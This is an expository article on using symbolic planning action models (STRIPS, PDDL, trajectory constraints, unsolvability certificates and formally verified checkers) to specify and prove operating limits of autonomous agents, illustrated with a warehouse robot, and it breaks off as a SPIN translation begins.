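# Symbolic planning models for specifying and verifying the operating limits of autonomous agents

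## What an action model is and how it describes an agent's limits

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. A planning program needs a description of its surroundings, usually an action model, which formally states the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. Researchers first wrote these models so that robots could work out their own plans. The models can also help check whether a warehouse robot, a spacecraft or a software agent could ever get into a dangerous state. A person writes down what the agent can do, and a computer searches through the consequences to check them against an operating limit. An operating limit is a stated boundary on an agent's actions, on the states it may enter, or on the order in which it acts.

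Any guarantee from such a search is about the model. It applies to the machine only to the extent that the model matches the machine and its environment. Most of the difficulty is in achieving that match.

### States, actions and plans

A fact is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at the Dock". A state is the set of facts true at that moment; every other fact counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must be true in a state for the action to be applicable there, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a condition that a state may or may not satisfy. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) combines these in a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩ of the facts, the actions (or "operators"), the initial state and the goal.

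One rule moves the model from state to state. Write del(a) for the facts that action a makes false and add(a) for those it makes true. If the preconditions of a hold in state s, the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is s with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts put in. If a precondition fails, there is no next state at all. The model simply has no account of what would happen if the agent tried anyway, and this matters later.

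A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. A state is reachable if some sequence of applicable actions leads to it from the initial state, even if the state is undesirable. A planner searches for one path that reaches the goal, but a safety check has to consider every possible path, because a single unsafe one is enough to fail the check.

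### STRIPS and PDDL

The logical ancestor of these models is the situation calculus. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) set it out as a way for a program to prove that a strategy would work. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that follows when person p performs action σ in situation s. Under one of the paper's axioms, if p is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key.

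The approach ran into the frame problem. Besides what each action changes, an author had to write down everything it leaves unchanged, such as the fact that a person who looks up a telephone number still has the telephone afterwards. For n actions and m changeable properties, this could take mn statements. Logicians now have workable solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* treats the technical version as more or less solved.

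STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, avoided the problem by adopting a convention that an action changes only what its description lists. Each operator had a name, a precondition formula, a "delete list" and an "add list", and anything on neither list stayed as it was. Nilsson and Fikes described the program in a technical note, *STRIPS* (1970), before they had finished building it, and then in a published paper, *STRIPS* (1971). Their worked example has a robot at place a and two objects, B at b and C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The program plans to go to c, push C to b, and then push B from b to k, which saves a trip because pushing C to b leaves the robot next to B. Fikes and Nilsson recalled in a retrospective that planning research concentrated on this simple formulation for many years afterwards and often used the STRIPS representation.

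Different groups still wrote their models in different notations, which made planners hard to compare. The committee of a 1998 planning competition, chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale, wrote a common notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) separates the domain (the types of fact and the actions) from the problem (the objects, the initial state and the goal), so that one domain can serve many problems. The committee meant the notation to express only the "physics" of a domain, and deliberately left out the "advice" that most planners also need about which actions are worth trying for which goals.

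### A robot in a warehouse

For example, an action model could describe a warehouse robot that fetches goods from the Store and brings them to the Dock, passing through the Aisle between them. The robot is in one of these three places, it is either loaded or unloaded, and there are either people in the Aisle or none. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes false | Makes true |
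|---|---|---|---|
| Move from x to a neighbouring place y | Robot at x | Robot at x | Robot at y |
| Load | Robot at the Store, unloaded | – | Loaded |
| Unload | Robot at the Dock, loaded | Loaded | – |

The first row covers four moves, so there are six actions in all. Under the STRIPS convention, the modeler doesn't have to state that loading leaves the robot where it is or that moving leaves the load on board.

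The robot starts at the Dock, unloaded, with people in the Aisle. The goal is to be back at the Dock with a load. No action in the table changes whether people are in the Aisle, so the robot can reach six states, loaded or unloaded at each of the three places. In two of them, it is in the Aisle with people. The five-step plan (two moves, load, two moves) passes through both.

The obvious repair is to add a precondition, "no people in the Aisle", to the two moves that enter the Aisle. In PDDL the move from the Dock then reads:

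```
(:action enter-aisle-from-dock
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-dock) (not (people-in-aisle)))
  :effect (and (at-aisle) (not (at-dock))))
```

Now the robot cannot leave the Dock. It cannot load, since the goods are in the Store, and it has nothing to unload. The starting state is therefore the only reachable state. The limit holds there, but delivery is impossible. Reporting only that "no unsafe state is reachable" would be true but rather misleading, which is a good reason to check that the goal is still reachable whenever one adds a limit.

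It also matters which moves get the precondition. Attaching it to all four would give the same result from this starting state. But a robot already in the Aisle when people appeared would have no permitted way out, so the rule would keep it in the situation the author wanted to avoid.

### The model gap

Suppose instead that the Aisle is empty. The robot checks, drives in, and then a worker walks in behind it. The robot obeyed the precondition, which is a limit on the action ("do not enter an occupied Aisle"), because nobody was in the Aisle when it moved. But it is now among people, which violates the limit on the state ("never be among people"). The two limits were equivalent in the model because the model assumed that people don't move.

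A model gap is any difference between the action model and the real system or environment. Planning researchers openly state one such gap as an assumption. Classical planning, the basic kind, assumes that the environment is fully controllable, fully observable, deterministic and static (*Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains*, 2023). "Static" means that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines exogenous events, or changes from outside, as events that cause state transitions beyond the decision maker's control.

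The model can include such events by giving people two actions, entering the Aisle and leaving it, which they can take at any time. All 12 states, including the 2 bad ones, are then reachable even with the precondition in place, and the search finds the accident that the first model left out. To prevent it, the warehouse needs something that stops people, such as a gate that locks while the robot is in the Aisle. With the gate in the model, 10 states are reachable, none of them bad.

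| Version of the model (start: robot at the Dock, unloaded, people in the Aisle) | Reachable states | With the robot among people | Is delivery possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fixed, no rule | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| People fixed, rule on entering | 1 | 0 | No |
| People come and go, rule on entering | 12 | 2 | If the people leave |
| People come and go, rule and gate | 10 | 0 | If the people leave |

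The apparent success in the last row also depends on the gate staying closed, and a worker who props it open brings the gap back. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023), which pairs each of the agent's actions with a reaction of the environment, has a similar gap. In its logistics example, roads open and close for repairs, and the agent learns of this when it checks the status of the routes. According to a footnote, a more realistic model would also let a road close while the agent is trying to take it. The example therefore leaves out the same kind of event as the worker walking in behind the robot, even though the model was built specifically to handle outside events.

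A model may also omit an effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is, but not its record of the spoon inside it. Preconditions may be missing too, and McCarthy and Hayes doubted that any list of them could be complete. For example, looking up someone's number and dialling it should put you in conversation with them, unless the page is torn out, the number is inked over, or the telephone system is down. One can add a condition for each difficulty and then think of another. Ghallab and colleagues made a small provision for this in PDDL, a flag that a modeller can set on an action whose preconditions are not all known. The flag restricts the action to standard contexts where it is sure to work.

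Before the rule can apply, a person or a sensor also has to decide which facts hold in the world, such as whether a worker leaning over the barrier is "in the Aisle". Even a flawless search over the model does not check that decision.

The founders of the field knew that a model of an action differs from the action itself. Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish an operator, which the planner applies to its world model, from the routine that actually moves the robot. They also considered operators with no corresponding routine, as placeholders for subproblems to solve later. McCarthy and Hayes went further and wrote that the result of an action that does not occur is not defined in the world itself, "but only in certain representations of the world". If they are right, any statement about what an agent would do under other circumstances depends on a model, and the practical question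 is whether that model is good enough for the purpose.

### Unable, forbidden and will not

"The robot does not enter the Aisle when people are there" can mean that the robot cannot enter, is not allowed to, or will not choose to. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one often does not support the others.

An action model most directly expresses what an agent cannot do. If no sequence of applicable actions leads to a state, the agent cannot reach that state in the model. McCarthy and Hayes defined "can" in much this way. They imagined the world as a set of connected automata, cut the output lines of one, and asked what sequences of signals on those lines could bring about, "quite apart from the conditions that determine what it actually will do". In their three-automaton example, the first automaton can put the second in state 1 and the third cannot, although the second will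 never enter that state. What counts as ability also depends on where one makes the cut. For example, a man who does not know the President's secret telephone number can dial its digits but cannot dial the President.

Prohibition is different, since people do forbidden things. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) contrasts a speed limit, which a driver can exceed at the risk of a penalty, with a password check, which stops a user without the password from logging in. In work on multi-agent systems, turning the first kind of rule into the second is called regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes it as making some paths through the model inaccessible, which reduces the agent's autonomy. The alternative is to leave the paths open and penalise violations.

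The precondition on entering the Aisle is a regimented rule. PDDL preconditions can express both physical constraints, such as "the robot must be at the Dock to leave it", and policies, such as "nobody may be in the Aisle", and the model treats them alike. This is accurate if an interlock blocks the wheels when someone is in the Aisle. But if the rule is only an instruction that the robot's controller might not follow, the precondition describes a robot that follows it, and a search over the model cannot reveal what the robot could do by breaking it.

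Other formalisms separate what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives each agent in each state a set of available actions and a non-empty subset of permitted ones. In eFLINT, a language for writing laws and contracts in executable form, a prohibited action still has its effects, and the system records a violation (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025, *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*). For example, if someone other than the auctioneer opens the bidding, the object still goes on display and the system records the violation. Conditions on what eFLINT calls physical actions, such as raising a hand, limit ability but not permission. A modeller can do much the same with an ordinary action model by leaving the moves unrestricted and labelling the 2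 crowded states as forbidden. The search then returns 6 reachable states, 2 of them labelled forbidden, which more accurately describes a robot that has been told to stay out but could still go in.

A prohibition must be worded just as carefully when other agents can act. Shi gives the example of a factory that may discharge any amount of a pollutant "as long as the fish is not killed". A total of more than 100 grams a day kills the fish, and a second factory upstream may discharge up to 60. The first factory's limit is 100 grams if the rule permits any amount that *admits of* the fish surviving, because the other factory might discharge nothing, but 40 if the rule permits only amounts that *ensure* survival. Shi proves that the two readings coincide when there is a single agent and every action has one outcome. The warehouse rule looked adequate at first for this reason, since entering an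 empty Aisle ensures that the robot is clear of people only if people cannot move.

PDDL's first version had a field for safety constraints, such as a rule that a software agent must not delete files without a backup on tape. Ghallab and colleagues required these constraints to hold only at the end of the plan, so a plan could violate one along the way if it satisfied it again by the end. Under that definition, the robot could drive through the crowd in both directions if it finished at the Dock. Later versions of PDDL support trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states or actions.

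An action model cannot establish that an agent will not do something it is able to do, because it does not describe how the agent chooses its actions. PDDL leaves this out by design. Predicting what the agent will do also requires a policy, which specifies the action it takes in each state. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) distinguishes between states from which a given policy avoids the unsafe region and states for which some safe policy exists, which the agent may not follow. An evaluator who has the agent's policy can check it against the model. Without the policy, the evaluator can only generalise from observed behaviour, and an agent that behaves well in a thousand runs may still be able to do harm in the next one.

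An agent that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its goals and however it chooses, so one can prove that a state is unreachable without a theory of the agent's motives. This is the main attraction of action models for safety. Prohibiting an action does not by itself ensure that the agent will not take it.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these methods comes in several kinds, and the gap between a model and the real system affects each differently. Theorems, including proofs that no plan can reach a given state, hold for every model that meets their assumptions. Events in a real warehouse can show that those assumptions did not apply, but they can't refute the theorems. Model checking automatically and exhaustively searches a model's behaviours for one that violates a stated property, so its result applies only to that model. Evidence from spacecraft operations is rarer but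 more informative about the gap, because the models had to work with real hardware far from anywhere it could be repaired.

Other researchers learn the action model from an agent's recorded behaviour or by questioning the agent, so they have to estimate the size of the gap. Monitoring studies use runtime monitors, which are programs that observe an agent as it acts and report or block violations of a specification. These studies therefore depend on what the monitor can observe. The most recent studies run controlled tests on language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually calls to software tools. In some of these tests, the experimenters can measure an agent's mistakes exactly because they wrote the environment and know its true action model, which is not available for an office network or a warehouse.

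## How limits are written and what can be proved about them

A modeler can write an operating limit into an action model as part of an action, a condition on every state, a condition on the whole sequence, or a rule about what the agent leaves behind. The form determines what there is to prove.

### Four ways to write a limit

The rule that kept the warehouse robot out of an occupied aisle was an added precondition. A precondition is checked only against the facts that hold when its action begins, and it restricts only that action, so this one did not apply when the worker walked in behind the robot.

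An invariant is a condition on every reachable state, such as "The robot is never in the Aisle with people." Adding one doesn't change the model's actions, so someone still has to check that the model satisfies it. Only two of the four versions of the warehouse model satisfy this invariant.

Some limits concern the order of events. For example, no single state shows whether the robot inspected the Aisle before driving in. Gerevini and Long introduced trajectory constraints for such cases in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (2005), and the 2006 planning competition used the notation. Three of its operators are useful for the warehouse. In the last column, a stands for "the robot is in the Aisle", p for "people are in the Aisle" and i for "the Aisle is inspected". G means "now and in every later state", and x W y means that x holds until y holds, or to the end if y never holds.

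| PDDL3 constraint | Meaning for the robot | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| `(always (not (and (at-aisle) (people-in-aisle))))` | It is never among people | G ¬(a ∧ p) |
| `(sometime-before (at-aisle) (aisle-inspected))` | An inspection precedes its first entry | ¬a W (i ∧ ¬a) |
| `(at-most-once (at-aisle))` | It has at most one unbroken stay in the Aisle | G (a → (a W G ¬a)) |

The last constraint makes delivery impossible, since the robot has to cross the Aisle twice.

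These formulas belong to linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi studied in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). The older form of the logic describes runs that never end, but plans do end, and this changes what some formulas mean. For example, "At every point, the robot is at the Dock then or later" requires the robot to be at the Dock infinitely often on an infinite run, but only in the last state of a finite one. Someone who reuses a formula written for infinite runs can therefore end up with a much weaker limit than intended.

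An `always` constraint rules out any plan that passes through a bad state. Unlike an invariant, it does not imply that other sequences of actions cannot reach that state, so it limits only an agent that takes its actions from the planner. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such constraints in *SafeGen-LLM* to prepare training data for a language model. One constraint forbids putting any block on top of a fragile one. They ran a planner on constrained tasks in four domains and kept only the plans that a separate validator accepted. Those plans obey the constraints, but this does not establish that a model trained on them will.

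Each limit so far names something the robot must not do, and people who write such limits forget some. Nothing stops a planner that has only a goal from changing the rest of the warehouse. Weld and Etzioni proposed two general rules for this problem in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). Under dont-disturb(C), every instance of the condition C that holds at the start must still hold after each action. Under restore(C), the agent may break an instance along the way but must restore it by the end, unless the goal requires the change. Neither rule requires the agent to fix what was already wrong. Their examples include the rule about backing up files to tape before deletion, which later appeared in the first version of PDDL.

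The gate locks while the robot is in the Aisle, so under dont-disturb(gate unlocked) the robot can never enter. Under restore(gate unlocked), it can cross any number of times, provided it doesn't finish in the Aisle. If the gate was already locked for maintenance, the robot can leave it locked under either rule.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define side effects partly by how they affect other agents. A plan may change a fact, leave another agent with a goal it can no longer reach, or spoil a plan that would otherwise have worked. Suppose the robot is at the Store and its only instruction is to leave. The shortest plan is a single move, which leaves the robot in the Aisle behind a locked gate and prevents a worker from crossing. A second move, to the Dock, lets the worker cross. Klassen and colleagues treat side effects as costs and use a cost-minimising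 planner to look for plans like the two-step one. The planner needs a model of what the other agents want and can do, which is a demanding requirement. Because it only minimises side effects, it may still accept one when every alternative is worse.

Neither approach can protect a fact that is missing from the model. If no fact records whether the floor is scratched, a plan that scratches it counts as having no side effects.

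### Compiling an ordering rule

Many planners accept only preconditions and effects, so a program must first translate a trajectory constraint into that form. It does this by adding a record of relevant past events to the state. The example here uses the constraint "inspect before entering" and leaves people out of the model for now, so the robot has six states (three places, loaded or unloaded). The robot also has an Inspect action, available at the Dock and the Store, which does not yet change the state.

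1. Add one fact, "Aisle inspected", which is false at the start.
2. Make this fact an effect of Inspect.
3. Make it a precondition of the two moves into the Aisle.

The new fact doubles the number of states to 12. Seven are reachable: the starting state, and all six combinations of place and load once the robot has inspected the Aisle. Delivery takes six steps instead of five.

This is what `sometime-before` means, but perhaps not what the warehouse manager intended, since one morning inspection covers every entry for the rest of the day. To require a fresh inspection before each entry, whoever writes the limit adds another step.

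4. Make entering the Aisle set "Aisle inspected" back to false.

In PDDL, Inspect and the move from the Dock now read:

```
(:action inspect-aisle
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (not (at-aisle))
  :effect (aisle-inspected))

(:action enter-aisle-from-dock
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-dock) (aisle-inspected))
  :effect (and (at-aisle) (not (at-dock))
               (not (aisle-inspected))))
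```

This version has ten reachable states, and delivery takes seven steps, including two inspections. Neither version requires the inspection to find the Aisle empty, so a robot that inspects, detects a crowd and drives in anyway complies with both. The author therefore still needs the precondition about people.

The same fact also helps to check a robot that might ignore the rule. The modeller allows entry without an inspection but gives it an extra effect, "rule broken", and then checks whether any reachable state contains "rule broken".

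When a constraint involves several facts, a compiler can use regression, which works backwards through each action to compute what must hold beforehand for the condition to hold afterwards. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling Them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) uses regression for PDDL3's untimed constraints. For "never among people", regression through a move into the Aisle gives "no people in the Aisle", the same precondition written by hand earlier. Loading, unloading and leaving the Aisle need no new preconditions.

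This compilation can hide accidents if people's movements are also actions in the model. Regression through "a person enters the Aisle" gives "the robot is not in the Aisle", and the compiler adds this as a precondition of the person's action. In the compiled model, a person then cannot enter the aisle while the robot is there, even if nothing in the warehouse prevents it. PDDL3 constraints are based on the assumption that the planner chooses every action, so an author who has added outside events must exclude them from the compilation.

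How much compilation adds to a model depends on the constraint. `always` needs no extra fact, and `sometime-before` and `at-most-once` need one each. The file that describes the model barely grows, but each new fact can double the number of states, so ten ordering rules can multiply that number by 1,024. Constraints on more complicated conditions may also need conditional effects, which occur only in some circumstances. Nebel proved in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2000) that no translation into plain STRIPS can always remove conditional effects while keeping the model reasonably small and the plans within a constant factor of their original length. Nested temporal formulas, which operating limits rarely need, can enlarge the model even more. The usual method turns the formula into an automaton that reads the state after each action, and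 the size of a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Unreachable states and unsolvable tasks

One can check whether a robot can ever be among people by making that the goal and running a planner. Any plan it finds is a sequence of actions that would put the robot there. If no plan exists, the task is called unsolvable, and the state is unreachable. "The agent cannot reach X" and "the planning task with goal X is unsolvable" are therefore the same statement about the model. Other limits can be checked the same way. An invariant holds exactly when no plan leads to a state that violates it, and an ordering rule holds exactly when no plan leads to a state marked "rule broken".

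Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for models made of true-or-false facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A model with n facts has 2ⁿ states, far too many to store, but a program can search them without storing them all. To decide whether state t is reachable from state s within 2ᵏ steps, it can try every possible halfway state m and check whether m is reachable from s, and t from m, within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. It needs to remember only about one halfway state for each level of halving. For a model with 300 facts, this method takes tens of kilobytes of memory and far longer than the age of the universe.

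"Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into planning. Bylander described a computer with limited memory as an action model, using facts for the memory's contents and actions for the program's steps. A plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A fast method for all planning tasks would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, and almost nobody expects such a method to exist. Planning with an LTLf constraint is still in PSPACE.

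Assuming that P ≠ PSPACE, as nearly everyone believes, the result rules out a checker that is always right and always fast. A particular model may still be easy to check. The warehouse has only 12 states, and many large models have structure that a planner can exploit. But a model with a short description can still be hard to search. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) discusses a domain in which an agent mends fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. The task is impossible if there are more than twice as many fuses as matches, which a person can work out by counting. Every solver in the paper's comparison seems to struggle with it, because none of them recognises that the fuses are interchangeable or counts them.

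Deciding whether a plan exists takes only polynomial time if all preconditions are positive and actions never make a fact false. This provides a quick test for any model, which ignores everything that actions make false, accumulates the facts they make true, and checks whether all the forbidden facts appear. If any is missing, the original model can't reach a state where they all hold either, because the simplification only makes more things possible.

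The quick test succeeds in the warehouse where people don't move and a rule restricts entry. The Aisle starts occupied and no action ever makes "no people in the Aisle" true, so the robot never enters. When people can move and there is a gate, the test is inconclusive. After a worker leaves, both "people" and "no people" are true in the simplified model, so the robot drives in and the forbidden combination appears, although it is impossible in the original model.

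Bylander's result also assumes that someone has already listed every fact and action. A PDDL file instead contains templates, such as "object x is at place y". Planners usually begin by filling them in with all suitable objects, a step called grounding. If 100 objects are suitable for each slot, a template with three slots produces a million facts.

Helmert proved in *Decidability and Undecidability Results for Planning with Numerical State Variables* (2002) that plan existence is undecidable in general for models with numeric variables, so no program can answer correctly in finite time for all of them. Two unbounded counters that actions can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to imitate any computer program, and no general method can decide whether programs halt. If some sequence of actions leads to the accident, a search through ever longer sequences will eventually find it.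 Otherwise the search may never stop, and ending it after a week shows only that no short sequence leads to the accident.

But Helmert's theorem applies only when quantities have no limit. Adding a battery that holds 0 to 100 whole units increases the warehouse model from 12 states to 1,212, which an ordinary search can still exhaust. A program can sometimes infer a bound that the model doesn't state. In Wang and Abdulaziz's cellar example, the number of lit matches has no stated maximum, but the agent can light each match only once. Their system infers such bounds and, when it succeeds, decides the task. Helmert's theorem is therefore a good practical reason to put explicit bounds on every quantity in a model.

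### Certificates that a state is out of reach

If a planner reports that the robot can reach a forbidden state, anyone can check the claim by following its plan step by step. A report that no plan exists includes no such evidence, so a reader can't tell whether the planner searched exhaustively or has a bug. To discourage guessing, the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks had a rule that disqualified a planner from a whole domain for one false claim of unsolvability.

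Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, describe what a planner could output instead. Write S[A] for all the states that one action can produce from states in a set S. The set S is a certificate that no plan exists if

1. the initial state is in S,
2. no goal state is in S, and
3. S[A] ⊆ S, so that no action leads out of S.

In a safety check, the goal states are the forbidden ones, so the task is unsolvable when the agent cannot reach any of them. This is the case exactly when there is a set of states S that contains the initial state, that no action leaves, and that contains no forbidden state. If the task is unsolvable, the set of all reachable states meets these three conditions. Conversely, any set that contains the initial state and that no action leaves must contain every reachable state, so if it contains no forbidden state, none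 is reachable.

For the warehouse with moving people and a gate, let S be the ten states in which the robot and people are not in the Aisle together. The robot starts at the Dock, so the initial state is in S. Every forbidden state is outside S by definition. Only the eight actions remain to be checked.

| Action | Why the next state is in S |
|---|---|
| Robot enters the Aisle (from the Dock or the Store) | It can do so only if there are no people there, and none arrive during the move |
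| Robot leaves the Aisle (to the Dock or the Store) | It is no longer in the Aisle |
| Load, Unload | Neither changes who is in the Aisle |
| People enter the Aisle | The gate lets them in only if the robot is elsewhere |
| People leave the Aisle | There are no people left there |

No sequence of these actions, however long, puts the robot among people. Proving this did not require listing the reachable states. If the model also recorded whether each of 20 crates had arrived, it would have about a million times as many states, but the proof would only need one more line for each new action. The proof also holds for every starting state in S, and it still holds if any action is removed. If the warehouse buys a forklift, only the forklift's actions need checking.

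Without the gate, the check fails at "People enter the Aisle", which is the accident in the previous section. However, a failed check does not always mean that there is an accident. In the version where people never move, the robot is stuck at the Dock and can never be loaded. The set of all states in which it is unloaded is still not a certificate, because an unloaded robot at the Store could load. A certificate has to exclude the Store, which the robot cannot reach. The set containing only the starting state works. The planner's search does the hard part, which is finding a set small enough to avoid the forbidden states and large enough that no action leaves it.

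A certificate also has to be short enough to write down. Eriksson and colleagues represent S by a logical formula instead of a list of states. They prove that a program can check the three conditions in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the task if the formula has a suitable form, such as a list of clauses with at most two literals each. The warehouse certificate is a single such clause, "not in the Aisle or no people there". Their version of STRIPS allows only positive preconditions, so "no people in the Aisle" and "gate unlocked" would have to be separate facts. The certificate would then need two more clauses to exclude states in which the Aisle is both empty and occupied, or the gate is unlocked with the robot inside. A standard planning technique finds clauses like these automatically by identifying pairs of facts that can never be true together.

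This doesn't contradict Bylander's theorem, because the certificate may be very long. Wang and Abdulaziz point out that its length is exponential in the size of the task in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are the same, which most researchers think they are not.

Eriksson and colleagues tried the method on 702 unsolvable benchmark tasks with the planner Fast Downward, allowing the planner 30 minutes per task and the checker 4 hours. With one search heuristic, the ordinary planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable, a version that also wrote certificates finished 136, and the checker confirmed 123, or 58% of the ordinary planner's total. With another heuristic, the numbers were 223, 191 and 155, or 70%. The checker's failures came from running out of time or memory, and the code was an unoptimised first attempt. A greater concern for safety work is that even the ordinary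 planner proved less than a third of the tasks unsolvable, although benchmark designers tend to choose hard ones.

Certificates can now also cover costs. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition on pairs of a state and the cost so far. The certificate contains proofs that the condition holds at the start, that every action preserves it, and that it excludes goal states reached at a cost below a bound B. An existing general-purpose proof checker can verify the central part. The method is meant to prove that a plan has the lowest possible cost, but it could also be used to count faults. If the accident is the goal, every mishap, such as a worker propping the gate open, has cost 1, and everything else has cost 0, then a certificate for B = 2 would prove that no single mishap leads to the accident. In the warehouse, the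 highest bound that can be proved is B = 1, because one propped gate is enough to cause the accident.

### Checking the checkers

A certificate lets people rely on a simpler checker instead of a complicated planner, but the checker may still have bugs. Researchers first learned this from programs that check plans. VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004, is the standard program for checking that each action in a plan is applicable and that the final state satisfies the goal. Patrik Haslum's INVAL does the same checks more slowly, but its code follows the definition of PDDL more closely.

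Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in both VAL and INVAL. VAL could accept an invalid plan because it confused a fact P about the objects OA and OB with a fact P about O and AOB, since both pairs of names spell OAOB when joined. No competition benchmark exposed this bug, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it. VAL also crashed on 111 competition instances, and INVAL never finished on some models with circular type definitions.

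One plan validator has been proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof uses a formal definition of the meaning of a large fragment of PDDL, and it shows that the validator accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines in Isabelle, compared with 163 in the validator INVAL and 224 in the validator VAL, so a reader has much less to inspect. The proved validator runs about as fast as VAL.

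A bug in a checker for unsolvability is more dangerous, because it can make an unsafe model look safe. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, found one in Helve, a checker written in C++. One of Helve's rules should test whether one set of actions is contained in another, but a wrong variable name made it compare a set with itself, so the test always passed. A certificate could therefore include the false step that the set of all actions is empty, which would imply that the agent can never leave its initial state. Other checks in Helve block the most direct way to exploit this flaw, but Nicodemus explains that someone could adapt the exploit to particular tasks. Nicodemus found the bug while proving the certificate rules correct in Lean 4, another proof assistant. The thesis completes that proof but not the verified checker, which still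 lacked code for representing sets of states.

Wang and Abdulaziz handle actions that take time and can overlap, which classical planning does not. They translate a task into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks, and run an ordinary model checker on the result. A verified program then checks the model checker's certificate. An error in the translation could produce a correct certificate for the wrong problem, so they proved in Isabelle/HOL that the translation is correct. Their theorem assumes that no action overlaps with another run of itself, that quantities are whole numbers, and that conditions which must hold throughout an action contain no "or".

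Another option is to verify the planner itself. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, did this in Lean 4 for A*, the most common search algorithm for finding optimal plans. They proved that it finds a plan whenever one exists, so a "no plan" answer needs no certificate. However, each improvement to the planner needs a new proof, whereas a certificate checker works with any planner that can produce the certificates.

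AI has made these proofs much easier to write. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend Wang and Abdulaziz's proof to numeric quantities, and Behnke and colleagues generated some of their proofs with Aristotle, an AI system for Lean. The proof assistant checks every step, so a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. People still have to read the definitions and the theorem's statement, because a proof assistant cannot detect whether the theorem states what they meant to prove.

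### What a checked certificate leaves to trust

Even if a verified checker accepts a certificate that the robot can never be among people, a failure at any of the following points could still cause the accident.

| What one still has to trust | How it could fail in the warehouse | Progress on removing the need |
|---|---|---|
| The proof assistant, the compiler and the computer | The checker's code is correct but the running program is not | The part of a proof assistant that everything depends on is small |
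| The program that reads the files | It drops a line, or opens last month's model | Abdulaziz and Lammich left their parser and command line unverified |
| Grounding | It omits the Aisle's second entrance | Wang and Abdulaziz and Behnke and colleagues leave this to future work |
| The formal definition of PDDL | The author of the model understood a construct differently | Proofs that the definition behaves as expected in simple cases |
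| The starting state and the forbidden condition | The author wrote "in the Aisle" but also meant the doorway | None; somebody has to read them |
| The match between model and warehouse | A worker props the gate open | None from the certificate |

Grounding programs use many optimisations, so they could plausibly contain undetected mistakes. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call the unchecked step between a specification and a solver's input a "trust gap". Their grounder logs each rewriting step, and an independent program confirms that the output is equivalent to the original. The extra checking time is within a small constant factor of the grounding time. Their system handles a fragment of first-order logic, not PDDL, so planning would need its own version.

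Verified software cannot close the gaps in the last two rows, but the certificate helps narrow them. The table of actions above relies on two facts about the warehouse, that the robot does not drive into an occupied Aisle and that the gate stays locked while the robot is inside. An engineer can test both on site. The closure condition also depends on the list of actions being complete, which is harder to test because someone might do something not in the table, such as pushing the stalled robot into the Aisle by hand.

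## Exhaustive checks of planning models, agent programs and learned policies

A model checker's exhaustive search can also show that a state is unreachable. If it finds a violation instead, it prints a counterexample, the list of steps that lead to the violation. Researchers have applied this kind of search to action models and to the programs and learned policies that choose an agent's actions.

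| What the search examines | Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | Can any sequence of actions break the limit? | The action model |
| Decision program | Can the program choose to break it, whatever its inputs? | The program and a list of its possible inputs |
| Learned policy | Can the policy's choices lead to a violation in the model? | The policy's internal weights and the action model |

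Checking the action model supports claims about what the agent is unable to do, while checking its program or policy supports claims that it will not do something even if it is able to.

### Translating a planning model

SPIN, a model checker that NASA researchers also used on spacecraft software, reads models in a language called Promela. To translate an action model, one turns its facts into variables, its preconditions into guards (conditions that must hold before a line can run) and its effects into assignments. For the warehouse where people come and go and there is no gate, the main part of the translation is a loop with one line for each of the eight actions:

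```
do
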